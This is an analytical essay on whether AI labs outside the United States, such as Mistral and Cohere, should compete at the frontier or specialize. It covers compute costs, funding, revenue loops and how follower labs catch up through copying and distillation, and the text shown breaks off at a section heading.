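# Should AI Labs Outside the United States Chase the Frontier or Specialize?

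## The labs, their resources and the choices open to them

The most capable general-purpose AI models come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Labs in Europe, Canada, the Gulf and the rest of Asia also build large models, with far less money. Fortune (2026), citing data from the research group Epoch AI, reported in June that the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power. The same article listed Toronto-based Cohere and Paris-based Mistral among the very few prominent companies that build large-scale models outside those two countries.

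People disagree about how AI labs outside the United States should spend their money. The labs could aim for the frontier, which is the highest level of general AI capability any lab has reached at a given date. They could instead follow the frontier at a distance or sell things the leaders don't offer. The choice depends largely on the resources needed to make a model.

### How a large language model is made

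A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In pre-training, the lab runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and code. At each step, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The model acquires the rules of grammar and chemistry without anyone writing them in, because they help with prediction.

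A pre-trained model can continue a text well but follows requests poorly, which post-training corrects. The lab first trains the model on examples of good answers, then usually turns to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as running code against its tests. A lab can also save effort through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. The lab pays for training once per model, but it pays for inference on every request.

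All of this takes compute, the computing power used to develop and run models, which people measure in operations, chips or money. For pre-training there is a handy rule of thumb: the number of operations is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their prediction error, L:

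L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the error that no model could remove, because part of language is unpredictable. A and B are constants. The other two terms shrink slowly as the model and its training data grow. If a lab divides its compute sensibly between model size and data, these exponents imply that ten times the compute removes roughly 30% of the error above E. The division matters a good deal. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with the same compute on less data.

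A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up with a model that is only somewhat worse, rather than ten times worse, which is why smaller labs can compete at all. But under the formula, each further 30% cut in the remaining gap takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

Prediction error is only a proxy for what a model can do, and pre-training is no longer the only stage where more compute improves capability. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that its new o1 model's accuracy on hard problems rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with how long the model reasoned before answering. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. They are the main hope of a capital-constrained lab, one that cannot raise enough money to match the frontier labs' yearly spending on compute.

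### Who the labs are

Mistral and Cohere are by far the largest of the labs outside the United States and China that have to raise their money from investors. The figures for the smaller labs below date from 2023 to early 2026, and later funding rounds or takeovers may have made them out of date, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. A dash means no revenue figure is given.

| Lab | Country | Funding | Revenue | Stated aim |
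|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | €3bn at a valuation above €21bn (September 2026) | Over $400m, annualized (February 2026) | Open-weight, "sovereign" AI at the frontier |
| Cohere | Canada, merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha | Up to C$7bn at C$35.7bn, first part closed (October 2026) | $240m a year, recurring (date uncertain) | Frontier models as an alternative to American and Chinese ones |
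| Upstage | South Korea | $45m (August 2025) | — | Document processing and Korean models for business |
| Sakana AI | Japan | About $135m at $2.65bn (November 2025) | — | Efficient models and agents suited to Japan |
| Sarvam AI | India | $41m (December 2023) | — | Models for Indian languages |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Government of Abu Dhabi | — | Open-weight Falcon models, some of them Arabic |
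| AI21 Labs | Israel | $208m at $1.4bn (November 2023) | — | Reliable models for companies |
| DeepSeek | China | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund (2025) | — | General AI, with open weights |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | About $560m from a Hong Kong listing (January 2026) | About $43m (2024) | General AI, with open weights |

Mistral, the best-funded lab in Europe, raised €3 billion in its latest round, led by Samsung Electronics. The company says no European technology firm has ever raised more equity at once. In its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral said it would use the money to significantly expand its frontier research, including more compute for training powerful models, and to fund infrastructure, sales and foreign expansion. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the company had raised €1.7 billion a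 year earlier at a valuation of €11.7 billion, so its valuation nearly doubled in twelve months.

In the United States, OpenAI was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), about 50 times Mistral's value. Anthropic went public in November at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), about 60 times Mistral's.

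A company's valuation determines how much of itself it must sell to raise a given sum. Mistral sold about a seventh of the company for its €3 billion. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, or some $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), and Oreskovic reported that another $26 billion of stock was going to strategic partners such as Google and Nvidia. Together, these shares amount to roughly 8% of Anthropic, but their value is almost five times Mistral's entire September valuation. Anthropic also had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it took in about as much in an average month as Mistral raised in its record round.

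Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, gave both the company's own valuation for Cohere's round, C$35.7 billion, and Bloomberg's, $20.5 billion. Bloomberg left out the new money, up to $5 billion. With that added and the total converted to Canadian dollars, the two figures agree. The revenue figure is less reliable. It comes from a Chinese news brief, CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), which dates it only to "this year". Cohere says its recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September, so even a slightly old figure would be well below the current one.

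The column of stated aims deserves some skepticism. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, an article on the French developers' site Developpez.com, describes a company that set out as a direct rival to OpenAI, lost ground because it lacked compute and funding, and now grows by selling guarantees of European digital sovereignty. By contrast, Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, claimed a technological leap and said the company would catch up with the American giants within a few months. Mensch had just raised money to reach the frontier, so he had a strong reason to predict success, but anyone can check the prediction in 2027. Cohere's ambitions have also moved toward the frontier. Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz,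 BCE* links its new funding to frontier models that would give customers an alternative to the leading American and Chinese companies.

### The options

Full frontier competition means building general-purpose models that match the best in the world at release, in every generation. Customers pay for capability, so the lab needs no other selling point. The measure of success is the lag in months between a frontier model reaching a capability and the lab's own model matching it, which needs to be close to zero.

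A fast follower aims to stay a fairly steady number of months behind the frontier, at much lower cost. Its models are often "open-weight", meaning that it publishes the weights so others can run and adapt the models on their own machines. Chinese labs have made this combination familiar, but following and publishing are separate decisions, and a frontier lab could also release its weights. A lab that gives its model away has to earn money from something else, such as hosting or customization.

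Some labs sell customers, typically banks, ministries or armies, control over where their data go, who can alter the model and who can switch it off. This is usually called sovereign AI, but people use the term for quite different things. Mistral's version gives control to an organization and has four parts: data that stay inside the organization, models that the customer can control and customize, private and predictable compute, and production systems that the customer can audit. A bank in Singapore could have all four by running French weights on its own servers, with no Singaporean lab involved. Fortune (2026), in an April article on efforts in countries including Japan, South Korea, Israel and the UAE, used the term to mean local companies building their own powerful models on local infrastructure, in line with the country's priorities. A lab can provide organizational sovereignty to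 a foreign customer, but it can hardly provide this national kind.

A regional-language lab builds models that work better than frontier models in a language such as Hindi, Korean or Arabic, and that cover local law and customs more fully. Its business depends on its model's advantage over the best general model in that language. That advantage shrinks if general models improve faster than the lab's model, even if the lab's model is also improving.

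Single-task models do one job, such as reading scanned documents, turning text into speech or translating. They can be small, which makes them cheap to train and run. The lab needs to beat frontier models only at that job, on quality or price.

Labs often combine these options. Mistral does nearly all of them. It publishes weights, rents out compute, sells control to large companies, offers separate models for document reading and speech, and says it is heading for the frontier. Cohere's Command models are open and run inside the customer's own systems. Combining options splits a lab's computing power, since a chip that is training a speech model isn't training the flagship. But some combinations are nearly unavoidable. A lab that sells control needs a model to put under the customer's control, and few customers will accept a very weak one. The lab can develop that model itself or build on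 somebody else's. According to CFi.CN, Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known model developer, gave up frontier models for software that fits AI into its customers' systems.

### What keeps the firm alive and what serves the country

A lab needs to choose whichever of these options will keep it in business, which depends on who will pay, how much, and whether the money will arrive before its last funding round runs out. A government has to consider what serves the country, and it can do something no domestic lab would propose, which is to buy access from the American labs. This gives the country's hospitals and offices the best models immediately and requires no capital, but the foreign company, or the state behind it, could change the terms or cut off the service. A government can also run a foreign open-weight model at home, which secures the data and the operation of the system but not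 the supply of better models later.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, treats some dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable. It sets out four approaches for middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that have significant economic or technical power. They can specialize in one part of the AI supply chain, align with one of the two superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. None of these strictly requires a national lab that trains large models. A country might get more leverage from producing memory chips or chipmaking machines than from a model eight months behind the best.

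A government may also want a lab that the market won't support, as a kind of insurance. That insurance has value even in years when nothing goes wrong, but the lab earns revenue from it only if somebody pays for it. Public money in the recent funding rounds looks partly like such a payment. Stanciuc explained that the European Commission set up the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led Mistral's round, so that the continent's largest technology companies would not have to raise their money abroad.

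A lab can also do well without benefiting its home country much, for instance by moving or selling itself to a foreign buyer. Canada seems to have had this in mind when its government agreed to put up to $1.14 billion into Cohere. Dina reported commitments from Cohere, which plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. Germany also has interests in Cohere. After the merger with Aleph Alpha, which still needed regulators' approval in September, Cohere is to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). Aleph Alpha had less than €1 million of revenue in 2023, CFi.CN reported, so joining a larger company is an obvious way for it to survive, but it is much less clear whether Germany is better off with a shared headquarters than with a weak lab of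 its own.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, argues that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a handful of foreign providers and build systems they control from end to end. This is a somewhat persuasive answer to the government's question, but Gomez has a commercial interest in it because Cohere sells such systems. Cohere would also be a foreign provider in most of the democracies that might take his advice.

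## What it costs to stay at the frontier

The cost that news reports give for a new model normally covers only the final training run, which produces the version the lab releases. Before that run, the lab has tested ideas on smaller models, generated synthetic training data and trained models that it will never release. All of this work, including the final run, makes up the lab's research compute, and a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for all of it every year.

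### The final run is a small part of the bill

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares spending on final training runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax, which makes chat and video models, had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last column below is simple multiplication.

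| Lab | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | About $480m |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | About $32m |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | About $27m |

Anyone who took $27 million for the cost of developing Z.ai's models would be wrong by a factor of eight.

Labs rarely publish what a final run cost, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the number of operations:

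cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can do under ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves, which is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the division gives the number of chip-hours. The last term is the hourly rent for one chip.

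OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that training it took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations, so 2 × 10^25 is a reasonable middle value. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 30% utilization, it performs about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the training run would take 18.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $37 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's spending on research compute that year.

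The error bars on such a figure are wide. Denain and Wu allowed for utilization of 15% to 35% in pre-training and rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour. GPT-4o's run would have cost $12 million with the most favorable value for every input and $280 million with the least favorable. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations to get more realistic ranges. They also give two ranges for utilization during reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the appendix's range would make that stage two to five times as expensive.

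MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost between $5 million and $51 million (a 90% interval). Without the Hailuo family, the share spent on final runs drops from 22.6% to about 12%, with an interval of 6% to 24%. The OpenAI total comes from press reports on documents that investors saw in September 2024, so part of it was a forecast. Most of OpenAI's spending on final runs went to one model, GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Middle values give a cost of about $400 million. If every input were at its upper limit, the cost would be $1.2 billion, still only a quarter of the spending on research compute. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but final runs are unlikely to account for most of the spending.

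These are shares of spending. The final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often while researchers find out why jobs failed.

### What the rest of the money buys

Much of it goes on finding out what to do in the final run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't learn which of their ideas work. Tadepalli uses a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

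(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a lab with the same staff as the leader and a tenth of its research compute improves its methods at about 35% of the leader's speed. With a hundredth of the compute, it improves them at about 13%. These figures are rough because nobody knows the exponents well. As noted earlier, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can train a model that is only somewhat worse, provided its methods are equally good. If it had to discover all its own methods with that compute, it would also fall further behind every year, which is why learning from the leaders matters so much to smaller labs.

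Algorithmic discoveries also require increasing amounts of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year.

The cost of a model's final training run can fall while the cost of staying at the frontier rises. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. Yet OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A rival that based its budget on the cost of the latest model's final run would have wrongly concluded that keeping up was getting cheaper.

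### Budgets that quadruple

Anthropic's spending is the easiest to follow, because the company had to publish its accounts before going public. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* traces its compute spending from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the first-half total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus the second-quarter figure in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

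| Period | Anthropic's compute spending | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43bn | — | — |
| 2025 | About $6.8bn | $4.5bn | $0.66 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.3bn | $4.7bn | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6bn | $11.6bn | $2.07 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10bn | $17.0bn | About $1.70 |

Fourfold annual growth would put 2024 at around $1.7 billion. The latest jump reflects higher prices as well as more chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that about half of the third-quarter bill was for compute that Anthropic bought at short notice, which the company says costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. A small lab that can't commit to years of payments may have to pay those higher prices for much of the compute it rents.

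OpenAI is spending even more. It has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also estimated, in H100-chip equivalents, how much computing capacity five American labs were using for research and inference combined at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Capacity, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
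|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25m to 2.19m |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01m to 2.55m |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84m to 1.72m |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61m to 1.64m |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62m | 0.55m to 0.70m |

OpenAI had only about 103,000 of these units two years earlier. Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic need care because both sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, didn't pay for the compute and booked only 20% of the revenue.

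Mistral's record funding round of €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) would pay for about one month of Anthropic's compute, which costs $3.3 billion a month at an annual rate of $40 billion. A year of Mistral's revenue, at the rate it reported in February, would pay for less than four days.

This comparison may be unfair to Mistral, since much of Anthropic's compute is used to answer customers' requests and Mistral has far fewer customers. Research accounted for about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that share still holds, the round would pay for seven or eight weeks of Anthropic's research compute. But only part of the money is meant for research, and Mistral also has to pay salaries.

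Mistral's new money would have covered Anthropic's compute for all of 2023 eight times over. Mistral started that spring and has since raised a sum that would once have put it level with a frontier lab, but the frontier labs' budgets grew much faster.

### How revenue turns into compute

Growth like this takes revenue as well as investors' money. A lab with a popular product uses its revenue to rent more chips, some to serve customers and others to run experiments. The experiments lead to a better model, which attracts new customers and which existing ones use for more of their work. The extra revenue pays for more chips. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August.

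A lab that runs its own large service can also move chips from serving customers to research when it needs to, while a lab with few customers has no such reserve.

Expected revenue matters as well as current revenue, because a lab can borrow against it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the financing behind Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then under $9 billion, so it couldn't pay for this itself. Instead, it promised to lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for five years. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose payments will repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can try to recover their money from the chips.

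Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has also promised lenders that it will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that difference, because the guaranteed lenders also have first claim on the money. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centers to house the chips, and Google partly guarantees the rent.

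Anthropic obtained nearly $50 billion of infrastructure without having that much money. Lenders had to believe it would still have customers in five years, and suppliers had to want the sale enough to share the risk. Mistral's shareholders include Nvidia and Samsung, which both profit from sales of AI hardware and could conceivably offer a similar guarantee. But Mistral would still have to make the lease payments, and a company with revenue of a few hundred million dollars a year can't credibly promise several billion.

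The Chinese labs' accounts show that, without a large product, developing models can cost far more than a lab earns. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about 90 cents on research compute for every dollar of revenue in 2025. MiniMax spent nearly three dollars per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of that year, and Z.ai spent nearly seven in the first half. Even so, both had only a small fraction of Anthropic's research compute.

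Labs with large products can also outbid the others for chips. The chip analyst Dylan Patel (2026), interviewed in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, describes this as a strong force toward centralization, because the two companies make more money from each unit of compute and so can pay more for it than anyone else. If an hour on a chip brings one lab $4 of revenue and another lab $2, the first can afford to rent it for $3 and the second can't. Scarcity makes this worse for the poorer lab, because the richer one sets the price.

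A lab can enter this loop without already having a large product. Anthropic did it with investors' money when a year of compute cost less than half a billion dollars, and Google DeepMind has a parent company that can pay. A lab starting now would need a parent company or a government willing to lose tens of billions of dollars before enough customers arrived, and it would need to persuade those customers to leave models that were still improving.

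### Meta and xAI

Money and chips are not enough to put a lab at the frontier. Meta and xAI have both, yet the strongest public models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta can pay for AI out of its advertising business. After its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and went on an expensive hiring spree. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the new lab ended that year with over 80% of Anthropic's computing capacity, and the uncertainty is large enough that it may have had more than Anthropic.

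xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. It had about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 and has built quickly since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data center in the world. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own models. Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year to Keep Claude Alive* gives the price in one SpaceX filing as $1.25 billion a month through 2029. Anthropic and SpaceX have signed further deals since, and Forlini puts the total at up to $120.5 billion.

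A company would have little reason to rent its chips to a competitor if it expected to earn more by using them itself. SpaceX may simply have found a good business, and the rent could pay for a great deal of research on its own models. Still, the deal is what one would expect if the revenue loop is real and chips go to the lab that makes the most money from them, even when a rival owns the data center.

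Meta and xAI also show that the loop can break after a lab has the compute. Both bought compute easily but struggled to turn it into a model that customers preferred, and two examples aren't enough to establish whether they lacked the right researchers, made poor bets or started too late. Anthropic is further evidence that a lab's revenue depends on more than its compute. It had about two thirds of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and by the following summer its reported revenue was well ahead, though counting partners' sales in full may account for part of the lead.

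Compute doesn't determine the ranking among labs that each have about a million chips, which is only mildly encouraging for a lab short of capital. Meta and xAI are evidence that a lab can have plenty of compute and still fall behind, but not that a lab can reach the frontier with very little.

### If investors pull back

The leaders' spending depends on continued growth, and there are reasons to doubt that growth will continue at this pace. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 exceeds its annualized revenue as of August, even before salaries. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, which means OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar it took in.

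Anthropic is closer to breaking even. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, the company made a profit. But its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. If competition keeps pushing prices down, each dollar spent on compute will bring in less revenue to spend on more compute.

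The companies that build the data centers are stretched too. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate. AI shares have since fallen, and The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* reported that the Nasdaq lost 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record.

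A downturn could hurt the leaders badly, because they have promised to pay for compute they don't yet need. Nolan put Anthropic's total spending commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments are spread over many years, but they won't shrink just because customers spend less.

So far, though, investors have kept funding the strongest lab. On November 17, less than two weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, for $56 billion to $63 billion. The company raised about 50% more than the top of that range. At the end of September, it already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover more than three years of compute at the current rate.

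Weaker labs can't count on that kind of reception. They have little revenue, so they depend on investors to fund another round, and those investors can leave long before the leaders' customers do. Mistral was fortunate to raise its money in September. Cohere had closed only part of its round by October, although the Canadian government's share probably depends less on the stock market than a venture fund's would.

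A long slump might still help a small lab with cash and few fixed commitments. If the leaders stopped buying compute at short notice, rents would probably fall, and the same money would pay for more experiments. But even if rents halved, Mistral's latest funding round would buy only about as much compute as Anthropic now uses in two months.

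## How a lab with less compute keeps up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, yet Chinese labs with budgets like theirs keep releasing models that match the best American models from a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines how a lab could do this with a tenth of the leaders' compute. The lab can invent more efficient methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train its models on the leaders' outputs.

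Saving compute narrows the gap only if the lab with less compute saves a larger share than its rival does. Suppose the rival has ten times as much compute. If both labs adopt a method that halves the compute needed to train a given model, each can train a better model than before, but the rival still has ten times as much compute.

### Inventing better methods

A shortage of compute pushes researchers to use it more efficiently, and DeepSeek is the usual example. Its multi-head latent attention shrinks the record a model keeps of the text it has already read, which takes up a lot of chip memory when the text is long. Its group relative policy optimization reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning by removing the second model that labs had often trained to estimate an attempt's score, as a baseline for judging whether the attempt was good. DeepSeek instead had the main model attempt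 each problem several times and used the group's average score as the baseline.

Epoch AI suggests that poorer labs may also take more risks, because a failed training run costs a frontier lab many times more. This is true in dollars, but final training runs took up a slightly larger share of Z.ai's research compute than of OpenAI's, so it's not obvious that Z.ai can afford to take more risks.

The richer labs have stronger advantages. Labs use most of their research compute for experiments, so those with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions, including the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, which favors labs that can afford them. Richer labs can also attract researchers with higher pay. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000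 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

Google and OpenAI, which both have abundant compute, developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. They may not have needed all that compute to come up with the ideas, but this record gives little reason to expect labs with less compute to invent more than they do. DeepSeek published its methods, so the leading labs can use them too. Epoch AI concludes that inventing new methods doesn't give labs with less compute an advantage and may well favor those with more.

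### Copying the leaders' methods

A lab that copies a method doesn't have to run the failed experiments that led to it. Researchers talk to one another and change employers, and they can sometimes reconstruct a method from hints. Just knowing that a method works lets a lab commit people and chips to it with much less risk.

Reasoning models offer the best example of a lab with less compute keeping up. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with similar scores, 130 days later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Several other labs also had reasoning models within months.

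A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a copy of DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, about seven months after the original appeared and before DeepMind had published the details. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the compute but scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

The leaders copy too, and they may be faster. Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Even if a follower understands a new method immediately, training a model with it might take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. Z.ai and MiniMax still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything.

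Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute. It may slightly underestimate how much copying helps labs that are behind, though. Researchers and ideas move in both directions, but a lab that is behind has more to learn from the leaders than they do from it.

### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation is the channel most likely to favor the follower, because a lab at the frontier can't buy access to a model much stronger than its own. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, discards answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. Strictly speaking, distillation means training one model to match the probabilities that another gives to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the text, which carries less information, so a leader can distill its own models more effectively than a rival can.

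DeepSeek showed how well this can work with little data. It trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 800,000 examples produced by R1. At about 5,000 tokens each, the examples total about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pre-training. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on AIME and MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token.

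| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37bn | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32bn | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14bn | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7bn | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5bn | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA. The smallest model did fairly well on MATH but not much better than guessing on GPQA, a four-choice test. Short mathematical reasoning seems to fit into a small model much more easily than broad scientific knowledge does. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach the same score several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. A lab that looked only at MATH would badly overestimate what distillation can do.

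There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the American nonprofit Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI tentatively infers from such cases that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks.

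In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained around 10,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. That would be enough to improve a model's post-training considerably.

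Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a stake in its account, and nobody outside those companies knows how much the data helped. Analysts have also looked for the leaders' characteristic words and phrases in other labs' models. This method suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence and mentions similar suspicions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

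A lab that learns from a leader's model can gain only the abilities that model already has. To solve long tasks reliably, a model also generally needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so the lab still has to build practice tasks and graders and pay for the compute.

### How much of a tenfold gap remains

Epoch AI judges that these channels probably narrow a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. If distillation is worth a factor of three to five, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can do about as well as one with a third to a half of it. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough that changes this, but the clearest recent breakthrough, reasoning models, came from OpenAI.

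This judgment concerns matching the leaders at the same time, which is much harder than matching them later. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about an eleventh of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. A lab with a tenth of the compute can evidently get close to a frontier model about half a year after its release.

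Some followers face a gap of more than tenfold, as Mistral does with Anthropic. Mistral's main constraint is money, while American export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy.

### Measuring the lag

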